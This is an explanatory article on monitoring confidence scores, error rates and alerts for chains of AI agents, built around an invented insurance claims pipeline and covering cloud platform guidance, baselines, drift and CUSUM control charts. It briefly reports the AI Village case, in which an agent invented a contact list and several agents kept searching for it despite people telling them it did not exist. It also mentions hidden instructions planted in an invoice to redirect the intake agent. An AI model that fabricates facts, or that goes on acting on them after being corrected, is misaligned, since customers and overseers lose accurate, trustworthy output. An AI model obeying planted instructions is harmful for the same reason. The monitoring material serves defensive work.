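# Monitoring confidence scores and error rates of AI agents in production: what alerts detect and what they miss

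## Confidence scores, error rates and alerts in a system of several agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. When several agents pass work to one another in production, operators often chart a confidence score and an error rate for each. The confidence score is meant to express how likely the agent's output, or a whole run, is to be right. The error rate is the share of runs in which something fails. An alert notifies an engineer when either number changes suddenly. Operators hope that a change at one agent will give early warning of trouble at that agent or an earlier one. Whether it does depends on how the software produces the numbers and on what has gone wrong.

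The running example is an invented insurer that handles 2,000 claims a day with a chain of four agents. The intake agent turns the customer's form, photographs and invoices into a claim record. The policy lookup agent finds the customer's policy and the clauses that apply. The assessment agent decides whether the policy covers the loss and how much to pay, and the letter agent writes to the customer. If the lookup agent fetches the wrong policy, the assessment agent can apply that policy correctly and still get the wrong amount.

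Real insurers have built or planned similar chains. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that handle Australian claims for food spoiled in power cuts, including separate agents that check the customer's cover, check whether there was a storm, look for fraud and work out the payment. Suncorp, another insurer in Australia, planned to start with about five, according to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on talks with companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government's industry department, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare as of mid-2026. Where companies did link agents in stages, one agent typically passed the task on in a single step, with the original context attached. The insurer's assessment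 agent could, at least in principle, notice a bad claim record only if it also received the original invoice.

### Agents, handoffs and traces

Reid and colleagues define an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. The lookup agent, for example, might search the policy database by surname, find two customers, and search again by date of birth. The letter agent is a borderline case because it gives a single answer to a single prompt, without such a loop. This hardly matters for monitoring, since its letters can be wrong whether or not it counts as an agent.

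In a handoff, one agent passes its output to the next, either as free text or as a structured record with named fields such as policy number, incident date and amount. Ordinary software can check a structured record before the next agent starts. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that sends a booking agent a plain-text request with no departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class fare from the wrong city. With named fields, the check would have found the blanks and stopped the booking. But the check covers only the form of the data, so it would still pass a wrong policy number that has the right number of digits.

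A trace records what each agent received during a run, its intermediate reasoning, the tools it called and what they returned. Most of the data that operators chart comes from traces. iTnews reports that Suncorp planned to send the traces from all its agents and workflows to one central platform in real time. The invented insurer's chain produces at least 8,000 agent outputs a day, too many for people to read in full, so its operators need charts.

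### Technical errors and task errors

"Error rate" can refer to technical errors or task errors. A technical error is a failure that the software detects by itself, such as the policy database timing out, a tool call failing, or the intake agent producing a record that the next program cannot parse. A task error is an output that is wrong for its purpose, whether or not a technical error occurred. For example, the insurer pays for a burst pipe that the policy excludes, or the letter gives the wrong deadline for an appeal.

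Technical errors and wrong decisions can occur independently. If the database times out and a second attempt succeeds, the log records a technical error, but the customer still gets the right decision. A wrong decision without a technical error is more worrying. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that a tool call with a plausible but incorrect argument can return a result that looks valid, which later steps may treat as correct. Suppose the lookup agent searches for "J. Martin" when the customer is "J. Martyn". The database promptly returns somebody else's complete policy, and no technical indicator changes.

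Task errors also take longer to discover than technical errors, which reach the log within seconds. A task error becomes known only when a person or a reliable test establishes the right answer. Lin and colleagues count late, sparse or hard-to-verify feedback among the main reasons why methods developed for single questions transfer badly to agents. A customer whom the insurer wrongly refused may appeal after three weeks, by which time the chain has handled another 42,000 claims. A customer who was overpaid has little reason to report it, so that error stays unknown unless an auditor happens to check the file. Complaints therefore give a biased picture of task errors. A live error chart on its own shows only technical errors, so to estimate the real rate of task errors the insurer needs a checked sample, meaning outputs whose correctness people or a reliable test have established.

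### Where a confidence score comes from

Confidence scores are attractive because the operator can get one for every output on the same day, without knowing the right answer. There are several ways to get one, and they measure different things.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives a score for the whole output. This score depends on wording as well as fact. "Burst pipe" and "water escaping from a pipe" may mean the same thing to a claims assessor, but the model divides its probability between them, so each looks less certain than the underlying judgment. A three-page letter also scores lower than a one-line refusal simply because more probabilities are multiplied. Averaging per token reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A variant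 shows the model a question with its proposed answer and uses the probability of the word "True" instead of scoring the full text.

An operator can also get a confidence score by prompting the assessment agent to end each decision with a number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is. The agent generates this number as text, by the same process that wrote the decision, and Lin and colleagues report that such numbers tend to be high and round.

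Another way to measure confidence is to run an agent several times on the same input. If the assessment agent approves a claim in nine of ten runs, this method gives a confidence of 0.9. For free text, semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Actions are harder to group because two different database queries may fetch the same policy, and the same query may return different records after the database changes.

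Some researchers train a separate predictor of success. It can use either the record of the whole run or the model's activations, the numerical values inside the network as it writes. A predictor that uses activations is called a probe. Lin and colleagues review studies that found signs of error in the activations that did not appear in the text. They found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions still works on long series of tool calls, which make up most of an agent's work.

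An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output. It receives the claim, the decision and a list of criteria and returns, say, 2 out of 5 for "the policy wording supports this decision". It is a mistake to put this score on the same chart and label it confidence. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whose uncertainty a score expresses from which component computed it. On that distinction, the judge's score is its own rating of the decision's quality, and it can be 2 out of 5 while the assessment agent reports 95 out of 100 for the same decision. A fall in the judge's scores may mean that the agent has got worse, or that somebody has changed the judge's instructions. The judge can also miss the same errors as the agent. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both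 wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Access and cost will often settle the choice before quality does. The table follows Lin and colleagues for every source except the judge.

| Source of the score | Access it needs | Cost for each output |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's provider must expose them | No extra model run |
| Number the agent states | Text output only | A few more words in the same run |
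| Agreement among repeated answers | Text output only | One model run for every repeat |
| Predictor that reads the run | Varies with what it reads; usually past runs with known outcomes for training | Grows with the length of the run |
| Probe of the internal state | The model's activations, which many deployed agents do not offer; usually labelled examples | Very little beyond the run itself |
| LLM judge | The output and whatever evidence the judge should check it against | At least one further model run |

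At the insurer's volume, running every assessment ten times would mean 20,000 assessments a day, so an operator who relies on agreement between runs would probably use this method on only a fraction of claims. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes almost no extra computation and works with any commercial model, but experiments are needed to show how well the number tracks success.

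The scores of individual agents also cannot simply be combined into a score for the chain. Suppose each of the four agents is right on 95% of claims, and no later agent repairs an earlier mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chain gets 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of claims right. If all four agents fail on the same claims, it gets 95% right, and if no two ever fail on the same claim, it gets 80% right. Lin and colleagues use a two-step agent whose successes depend on a coin toss to prove the general point that accurate confidence at each step does not determine the success of the whole run. For the insurer, the difference between 80% and 95% is 300 claims a day, and the four agents' charts could look the same in both cases.

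### Alerts and baselines

An alert is a rule that compares a current value with a baseline, the past values taken as normal. The insurer might average the assessment agent's confidence over each hour, compare the result with the same hour on the previous 28 days, and notify an engineer if it is more than 0.05 lower.

Averaging confidence scores changes what they are evidence of. A score of 0.6 on one claim is a reason to send that claim to a human assessor, whereas a fall in the daily mean from 0.90 to 0.85 is evidence about the condition of the system and does not identify any bad claim. Xia and colleagues describe this kind of change in meaning in general terms and note that a signal can be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. So a confidence score that picks out doubtful claims fairly well may still make a poor alarm, and vice versa.

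A fixed baseline becomes outdated as the business changes, while a rolling one adjusts to those changes but also to slow faults. If mean confidence falls by 0.002 a day, each day's value is only 0.008 below the average of the previous seven days. An alert set to fire at 0.05 below that average would never fire, even though the score would have fallen by 0.2 by day 100.

An alert can be false or late. A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the alert, and at 2,000 claims a day, a two-day delay affects 4,000 claims. A more sensitive threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. How many more depends on the volume of claims and how much the score normally varies. The same delay also costs more when automation speeds up payment. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that agents cut the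 processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars from around seven days to less than one, with human oversight still in place. An alert on the second day can still stop a payment if processing takes a week, but not if the claim was paid within a day.

### Drift and upstream corruption

A chain of agents that processes claims can go wrong without any program breaking. One cause is drift, a change over time in the inputs, the correct answers or the system's own behaviour. For example, when a provider updates the model behind an agent, the scores on identical claims can change.

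Covariate shift is drift in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input does not. For example, after a hailstorm, damaged roofs might go from 5% of insurance claims to 40%, while the correct decision on any given roof stays the same. If the agents report lower confidence on roofs than on stolen bicycles, mean confidence drops and an alert may fire. This is not strictly a false alarm, because the mix of claims did change, but the decisions may be as good as before.

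Concept shift is drift in which the right answer to the same input changes. For example, on 1 July the insurer's new terms begin to exclude phones left in parked cars, so the insurer should now refuse a claim that it would have been right to pay in June. If nobody has updated the assessment agent's instructions and nothing else it reads has changed, it makes the same decision with the same confidence as before, so its scores cannot reflect the new rule.

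Upstream corruption is wrong content that enters the chain at an earlier agent, tool, memory or data source, by accident or by attack. For example, a faulty import leaves the lookup agent with last year's policies for one region, or a fraudster submits an invoice with instructions to the intake agent hidden in the text. In both cases the assessment agent may receive a tidy, complete but false record. Reid and colleagues call it a cascading reliability failure when a receiving agent accepts an erroneous output as valid and builds on it.

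A real example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it for four days, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

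The insurer's operator monitors all of these cases with the same two lines on a chart, confidence and error rate. A hailstorm could lower confidence even though every decision is still right. If the system uses last year's policies, the insurer could pay the wrong amounts across a whole region without either line changing. The operator therefore needs to know which signal a given fault changes, and how soon.

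## How cloud platforms tell operators to monitor agents

Google and Amazon both sell tools for charting agent activity and raising alerts, and the default settings of those tools determine much of what an operator can see. Google Cloud documents each step from recording a trace to sending a notification. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes the Agentic AI Lens, a set of recommended practices that operators can follow using AWS products. These documents give no figures on how often the alerts caught a real fault.

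### From trace to notification on Google Cloud

Suppose the insurer's assessment agent runs on Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The insurer can attach an Online Monitor, a scheduled program that scores a sample of the agent's live traces. According to Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors*, the agent must send these traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that programs emit about how they run. A trace consists of spans, each recording one timed operation, such as a call to an agent or a tool. The monitor needs a span with the agent's name, its purpose and a conversation identifier. It also needs an event with the input and output messages, the agent's instructions and the tools it could use.

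The messages are usually not recorded unless someone turns recording on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes them optional because they are likely to contain personal data, but it requires an error type whenever an operation ends in an error. An insurer that keeps the defaults may therefore record that the policy database timed out but not what the assessment agent decided, so an LLM judge would have nothing to score.

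Once the messages are there, the monitor runs about every ten minutes. It picks traces that match the operator's filters, scores them and writes the results to a log. To limit the cost, the operator sets the percentage of traffic to score and a maximum for each run. If the insurer's 2,000 claims arrive evenly over the day, about 14 come in every ten minutes. At a sampling rate of 10%, each run scores one or two of them.

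An LLM judge does most of this scoring. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, an announcement from July 2026, describes a judge that writes pass-or-fail tests for each case, using the agent's instructions and list of tools, then grades the trace against them. One ready-made score, Task Success, measures whether the agent reached the user's goal, based on visible outcomes and confirmations in the agent's replies. This is a weak check on upstream corruption. If the lookup agent fetched last year's policy and the assessment agent paid out under it, the trace shows a completed payment and a clear confirmation, so the judge may well pass it.

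The monitor then exports its numeric scores to Cloud Monitoring, Google's general service for metrics and alerts, where the operator adds a rule. Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts* offers a template for each score and gives an example rule that opens an incident when Task Success falls below 0.8. Cloud Monitoring notifies the channels the operator has chosen. If there are none, it still opens the incident, but people find out only if they look at the alerting page.

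The example rule's description refers to an average over 30 minutes, but its settings compute a mean for each minute and add a duration of 1,800 seconds. In Cloud Monitoring, that duration normally means that every value in the half-hour must be below the threshold before the alert fires. Suppose three consecutive runs give means of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.85. Their average is 0.75, so a rule on the 30-minute average would fire, but the rule in the settings would not, because the last value is above the 0.8 threshold. With only one or two claims in each run, a single well-handled claim can stop the alert from firing. An operator who copies the example should first test it with artificially low scores to see when it fires.

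The rule also compares the score with a fixed floor, regardless of the agent's usual level. If Task Success is normally 0.95, it can drop to 0.81 and stay there without triggering an incident. If the score equalled the share of claims the agent handled well, that drop would mean 280 more badly handled claims a day.

Google argues that if operators score an agent the same way in development and in production, they can treat a drop in the production score as a sign of a problem with the agent rather than with the measurement. Using the same scoring removes one source of confusion, but a change in the agent's inputs (covariate shift) after a hailstorm can still lower the score. The scoring also stays the same only if nobody changes the judge's model or guidelines.

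### Baselines for each agent on AWS

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends comparing each agent with its own past behavior. The operator first collects two to four weeks of data on each agent, including the number of reasoning steps, the tools it picks, how often it passes a case to a person, the number of tasks it completes and the distribution of its confidence scores. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, then learns a normal range for each metric and flags values outside it. For the insurer, this could reveal that the lookup agent now needs nine steps for claims that used to take four, even though it still finishes every claim without a technical error.

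AWS sends anomalies to three separate queues so that engineers don't get mostly trivial alerts and start ignoring them. A performance anomaly, such as a slow policy database, starts an automated investigation. A behavioural anomaly, such as the lookup agent no longer searching by date of birth, goes to a person for review. A security anomaly, such as the intake agent trying to reach the payment system, is escalated immediately. Because this arrangement sorts anomalies by symptom before anyone knows the cause, it can put an attack in the wrong queue. If a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, the first sign may be an odd choice of tool, and the alert would then wait for ordinary review.

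AWS also advises operators to plot anomalies next to deployment events. If the assessment agent's confidence drops at 14:00 and a colleague changed its instructions at 13:50, the engineer knows to check that change first. The trace can help with changes that the insurer did not make. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the model requested and the model that answered. If the insurer requests a model by its general name, it can then see when the provider moves that name to a newer version, as long as the provider reports the exact version. The import of last year's policies would not show up as an agent deployment, so the insurer should mark data imports on the same chart.

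AWS also advises operators to distinguish covariate shift, concept shift and a fall in output quality, because each needs a different repair. This advice is harder to follow because traces can show covariate shift, such as a surge in roof claims, but not concept shift, such as the new exclusion for phones left in cars. To detect concept shift, somebody has to compare the agent's decisions with the new terms.

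### Rolling and fixed baselines

AWS warns against setting a baseline at deployment and never updating it, since normal behaviour changes and the old baseline would eventually flag every day as abnormal. It suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It also presents rolling baselines as the remedy for gradual drift that never crosses a static threshold. But a rolling baseline can hide a fault that worsens slowly and steadily, as with the falling confidence score described earlier.

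Suppose the insurer's task error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the baseline is the mean of the previous four weeks. The rates in those weeks were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points lower than the current rate, so the current rate is always 0.25 points above the baseline.

| Week | Task errors | Rolling baseline | Gap to rolling baseline | Gap to the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
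| 4 | 2.4% | 2.15% | 0.25 points | 0.4 points |
| 12 | 3.2% | 2.95% | 0.25 points | 1.2 points |
| 26 | 4.6% | 4.35% | 0.25 points | 2.6 points |
| 52 | 7.2% | 6.95% | 0.25 points | 5.2 points |

An alert set one point above the rolling baseline never fires during the year, even though wrong decisions rise from 40 to 144 a day. If it were set one point above the starting level instead, it would fire in week 10.

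If errors rise by *s* points a week and the baseline averages the previous *k* weeks, the gap between them settles at *s*(*k* + 1)/2. With a rise of 0.1 points a week, a one-week window gives a gap of only 0.1 points, and it takes a 19-week window to reach one point. Baselines would therefore adapt fastest to a fault in the agents that developers change most often, which are perhaps also the most likely to go wrong. A more sophisticated band does not necessarily help. If its model also learns the upward trend, it will predict next week's rise and there may be no gap at all.

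A rolling baseline catches sudden changes, but only for a while. Suppose the baseline is the average of the previous four weeks, and errors jump from 2% to 4% and stay there. The gap between the current error rate and the baseline is 2 points in the first week, then 1.5, 1 and 0.5. By the fifth week it is zero, so the alert clears even though the fault remains. A fault that was already present when the operator collected the first baseline never produces a gap.

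The operator can address this by keeping a fixed reference alongside the rolling baseline. Alerts based on the rolling baseline can notify an engineer of sudden changes, and the operator can compare the current level with the fixed reference once a week. The fixed reference should change only when a person decides the new level is acceptable and records why. For an error rate like the one in the table, that decision requires a checked sample.

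AWS is right that a fixed reference also produces unwanted alerts. Suppose the agents get 6% of roof claims wrong and 2% of all others. When roofs go from 5% to 40% of claims, the overall error rate rises from 2.2% to 3.6%, although the agents are as accurate as before on both kinds. An alert set one percentage point above the reference would fire. The insurer can avoid this by keeping a separate reference for each kind of claim, but each error rate would then be based on fewer claims. The alert would still be useful to somebody, because the agents now get 28 more claims wrong each day, but the cause would not be a recent fault in the assessment agent's instructions.

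### Traffic between agents and the circuit breaker

A baseline for a single agent shows little about its handoffs. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* therefore recommends separate baselines for the traffic between agents: message volume, response times, which agents communicate with which, and the error rate for each pair. If errors rise between the lookup and assessment agents but not between intake and lookup, the engineer can start with the lookup agent's output. This helps when the lookup agent sends records that the assessment agent cannot read, but it misses a case where the lookup agent sends J. Martin's policy instead of J. Martyn's, because that handoff completes without an error.

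AWS adds a second layer of alarms on evaluation scores, which automatically grade qualities such as correctness and choice of tool. It suggests that a fall in these scores can warn operators of a problem before it becomes visible in the workflow as a whole. That is plausible if the evaluator can recognise the error, but an evaluator that sees only the wrong policy is unlikely to notice that it belongs to someone else. AWS does not report how often the scores give such a warning or how far in advance.

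AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* proposes a faster response to invented facts than an alert on a chart. It covers systems whose agents share a memory, where one agent can build on another's false statement. Before an output enters the memory, a grounding check scores how well it agrees with a reference text and rejects or flags it if the score is too low. For complex reasoning, an LLM judge also compares the output with the original context. If either check detects an invention, a circuit breaker flags everything the agent has written to memory in the current session, so that other agents don't use it until a person or an automated check has reviewed it again. It also alerts the other agents so that they can discard what they have already read.

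Suppose a customer's home policy does not cover floods. If the lookup agent writes "flood cover included" into the shared memory, the grounding check can compare this with the policy text, find no such clause and stop the claim before the assessment agent approves it. But if a faulty import has supplied last year's policy, which did include flood cover, the same sentence matches the reference, gets a high grounding score and enters the memory. The check can catch content that an agent makes up, but it depends on a correct reference, and upstream corruption often affects the reference itself. Speed also matters, because a message to discard false content comes too late if the customer has already received a letter containing it.

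### Metrics for alerts, traces for diagnosis

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects such as the metrics system Prometheus, published an article by engineers who had run AI agents in production for months. Their practice is more modest than the platforms' advice. They set alerts on metrics and use traces to find out what happened. The metrics include each tool's success and failure rates, the cost of each agent's sessions and the time agents wait for human approval.

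The engineers keep session IDs out of the metrics because Prometheus stores a separate series for every combination of labels. If the insurer used claim numbers as a label, it would create at least 2,000 new series a day and could eventually crash the server. The chart can therefore show that the lookup agent's searches fail more often, but the engineer has to open the traces to find out which claims were affected. The engineers also send traces in the background so that agents never have to wait for the tracing system. If that system is unreachable, the agents keep running, but some trace data is lost. An operator should probably also monitor how many traces arrive, because missing data can be mistaken for an absence of errors.

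The first alert these engineers recommend is on cost. An agent stuck repeating the same tool call uses more and more tokens, so they compare each session's cost with the agent's rolling average. Because a fast loop can spend a budget within seconds, they also set hard limits on steps and tool calls and block identical consecutive calls. They too call these limits circuit breakers, but unlike the AWS version, the limits stop a runaway agent without examining what it has written.

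Cost can occasionally reveal an upstream fault. If the lookup agent passes on an empty record, the assessment agent may search repeatedly for the missing policy, which raises its cost. A complete but wrong record doesn't trigger these extra searches. The engineers list plausible but subtly wrong output among the ways agents fail, yet the signals they list to watch include no confidence or quality score that might catch it. Their software automatically reviews finished sessions and passes suspicious ones to people, but it checks for loops, high cost and tool errors.

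### Which of these numbers are confidence scores

Google Cloud's dashboards show technical error rates for agents, models and tools in some views and response quality, safety and hallucination rates in another. Unlike the technical error rates, the hallucination rate comes from a model that grades outputs, and that model can be wrong. AWS uses the word "confidence" for different things. It recommends a baseline for confidence scores without specifying how to compute them, and elsewhere calls a second model's verdict a confidence assessment. It also warns against asking the model that wrote an answer how uncertain it is, since the model may sound just as sure about something it made up.

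| Metric | Source | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates of agents, models and tools | Google Cloud, CNCF | Technical errors |
| Error rate for a pair of agents | AWS | Technical errors, unless the operator defines it differently |
| Task Success, Tool Use Quality | Google | Scores from an LLM judge |
| "Confidence assessment" by a second model | AWS | Score from an LLM judge |
| Grounding score | AWS | Agreement of an output with a reference text |
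| Distribution of confidence scores | AWS | Confidence, if the operator supplies a real confidence score |
| Exact match with a known answer | Google | Task errors, where somebody has supplied the right answer |
| Tool choice, cases passed to people, cost | AWS, CNCF | Behaviour and resource use |

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a common list of standard field names, has the same gap. It has fields for the name, score, label and explanation of an evaluation, but none for an agent's own confidence. An operator who wants to chart confidence has to add a custom field and document which method produced the number. The evaluation fields do separate an agent's wrong decisions from failures of the judge. A decision the judge finds wrong gets a low score or a label such as "incorrect", while a judge that times out produces a result with an error type. An operator who counts both as agent errors would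 see a spike whenever the judge's provider had an outage.

These names may still change. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* says that the conventions on generative AI are now in a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. If an update renames a field that a chart uses, the chart may drop to zero even though the agents are working as before.

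### What practitioners told NIST, and what EU law requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners about such problems before most of these documents reached their current form. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from industry, research and federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, reports the results. It collects remarks from notes and passages from papers, so it shows which difficulties people raised but not how common each is.

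Participants asked how to tell that a model has become stale, whether anyone had established a baseline, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. One also asked how monitoring for drift changes when operators intervene more quickly. The insurer would have this problem if it corrected the assessment agent's instructions after every alert, because the chart would then show the combined effect of the fault and the repairs. Another participant was unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. AWS's three queues determine who looks at an alert, but not what that person should check.

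The lack of ground truth, meaning answers verified as correct, is harder to solve with software. Participants complained that good ground truth was missing, and according to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, correct answers after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable. Google's monitor can score a claim within minutes because it does not need the correct answer. To check the score, the insurer still has to pay somebody to read the policy and the invoice.

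Participants also had trouble with logs scattered over many systems. According to one of the papers, communication delays also make it impossible to record the state of all agents at the same instant. If the insurer's lookup agent runs at one provider and its assessment agent at another, an engineer may find the wrong payment in one log and the wrong policy in the other, with no shared identifier to connect them. OpenTelemetry has a field for a conversation identifier, but the field helps only if every agent in the chain passes on the same identifier.

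The EU AI Act is also making monitoring a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither article prescribes a confidence score or an alert threshold. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a chain that handles claims for burst pipes and stolen bicycles would probably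 not be covered.

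## How small a change an alert can detect: a claims pipeline in numbers

Google's example threshold of 0.8 and the ranges that AWS learns from past data come with no estimate of how large a fault must be for them to catch it. An operator can work this out in advance from the volume of work and the normal error rate. In this hypothetical example, an insurer's agents handle 2,000 claims a day and get 4% of them wrong, an average of 80 task errors a day. For now, the insurer learns the right answer to every claim on the same day. Real insurers don't, so they would have to wait longer than the delays calculated here.

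Then a faulty import gives the lookup agent last year's policies for one small region. The region has 0.8% of the traffic, or 16 claims a day, and half of these claims now come out wrong. In a second version of the case, the same import hits a large region with 16% of the traffic. (Both shares come from a real fault that degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025.)

### Control limits for the daily error rate

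The number of errors varies from day to day even when nothing has changed. If each of *n* claims goes wrong independently with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the daily error rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.04 × 0.96/2,000) = 0.0044,

or 0.44 percentage points, which is about nine claims. Statisticians call this distance one sigma. A control chart plots the daily rate and marks a limit some number of sigmas from the normal level, usually three. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a manual for software that draws such charts, describes limits of this form for proportions. For the insurer, the upper limit is 4% plus three times 0.44 points, or 5.3%, so the alert fires on any day with at least 107 errors.

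If the daily rate is normally distributed, it will exceed an upper three-sigma limit by chance on one day in 741 on average, according to *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013). That is about one false alarm every two years, which is tolerable.

The fault in the small region raises the overall error rate to 0.992 × 4% + 0.008 × 50% = 4.37%. That is about seven more wrong claims a day, or 0.84 sigma. The alert fires only if chance pushes the rate another 2.16 sigma above its new average, which has a probability of 1.5% a day. Detection therefore takes about 65 days on average, by which time the fault has caused about 480 extra wrong claims. In one case out of ten, it takes more than 148 days. An exact binomial calculation gives averages of about 54 days to detect the fault and 530 days for a false alarm to occur, mainly because error counts have a longer upper tail than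 the normal curve. The figures below for daily totals use the normal curve.

In the large region, the same fault raises the overall error rate to 0.84 × 4% + 0.16 × 50% = 11.4%. The insurer then has about 227 errors a day, far above the limit of 107, and the alert fires on the first day. The fault produces the same error rate among affected claims in both regions, but the large region has 20 times as many of them. In a region with about 3% of traffic, the fault would raise average daily errors to the limit, and the alert would have a roughly even chance of firing each day.

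### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

A daily limit ignores the previous days. If the insurer has 91 errors on Monday, 96 on Wednesday and 95 the following week, none of these days triggers the alert, although together they are suspicious. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds such deviations up. It works in four steps:

1. Express each day's error rate as a number of sigmas above normal, *z*. For 91 errors, *z* = (91 − 80)/8.76 = 1.26.
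2. Subtract an allowance, *k*, so that ordinary variation does not accumulate.
3. Add the result to yesterday's sum. If the new sum is negative, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alert when the sum exceeds a limit, *h*.

As a formula, the sum on day *t* is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*).

Without the reset to zero, the sum would fall far below zero during a long good spell, and a later fault would have to make up that deficit before the sum could rise above zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the allowance to half the shift that the operator wants to catch. Among charts with the same rate of false alarms, this choice detects that shift fastest. The insurer wants to catch a shift of 0.84 sigma, so it sets *k* at 0.42, and it sets *h* at 5. The table shows twelve invented days that start with the fault in the small region.

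| Day | Errors | *z* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 78 | −0.23 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 96 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 84 | 0.46 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 89 | 1.03 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 80 | 0.00 | 1.83 |
| 7 | 93 | 1.48 | 2.89 |
| 8 | 87 | 0.80 | 3.27 |
| 9 | 76 | −0.46 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 95 | 1.71 | 3.68 |
| 11 | 90 | 1.14 | 4.40 |
| 12 | 94 | 1.60 | 5.58 |

No day comes near 107 errors, but on day 12 the sum passes 5 and the alert fires. The sum was last zero just before day 1, which suggests that the error rate rose then. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a formula for estimating the size of the shift, which divides the final sum by the number of days since the sum was last zero and adds the allowance. Here the result is 0.42 + 5.58/12 = 0.885 sigma, which puts the new error rate at 4.39%, close to the true 4.37%.

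Twelve days is also the average for this fault. The usual shortcut for calculating it is Siegmund's approximation, which Maghsoodloo sets out with worked examples. Let *b* = *h* + 1.166, and let Δ be the average amount by which *z* exceeds the allowance. The average number of days until an alert is then

(*e*^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1)/(2Δ²).

During the fault, Δ is 0.84 − 0.42 = 0.42, and the formula gives about 12 days until an alarm. When nothing is wrong, Δ is −0.42, and the formula gives one false alarm about every 490 days.

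Part of this gain over the 65-day wait comes from accepting more false alarms, one every 490 days instead of one every 741. If the insurer lowers the daily limit so that the daily rule also gives one false alarm every 490 days, that rule still takes about 47 days to detect the fault.

Raising the alert limit, *h*, reduces false alarms but slows detection. With a limit of 4, the insurer detects the fault in 9 or 10 days but gets a false alarm about every 200 days. With a limit of 6, it detects the fault in 14 days and gets a false alarm about every 1,150 days, at least when the errors behave as the formula assumes. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models for unfairness between groups of patients, tested a similar change in 48 simulated runs. Doubling the limit from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. It also cut the number of runs in which CUSUM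 found the planted change from 41 to 38, and those detections came later.

CUSUM is no better than a daily limit at catching large, sudden faults. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a two-sided three-sigma chart with a CUSUM tuned to a one-sigma shift. On average, the CUSUM needs 10 points to catch a one-sigma shift and the three-sigma chart needs 44, but for a three-sigma shift the CUSUM needs 2.6 points and the three-sigma chart 2.0. According to the chapter, operators often run both together, and an exponentially weighted average, which gives recent days more weight than older ones, detects small shifts about as fast as CUSUM. It is therefore a reasonable substitute if the monitoring software lacks CUSUM.

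After a repair, the operator can start the sum at half the limit instead of zero. According to the same chapter, this shortens the wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.35, while the average gap between false alarms falls only from 465 points to 430. The insurer therefore finds out sooner if it missed a few policies when reloading them.

All these figures are correct only if the insurer knows its normal error rate exactly. An estimate from 28 days of data is typically off by about 0.19 sigma, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but CUSUM adds that difference to its sum every day. If the estimate is too low by that amount, false alarms come about every 125 days instead of every 490, and if it is too high, the small fault takes 18 days to detect instead of 12. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a correction that widens the limits to allow for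 such errors, though wider limits slow detection slightly. A longer baseline also helps, provided the agents did not change while the insurer collected it.

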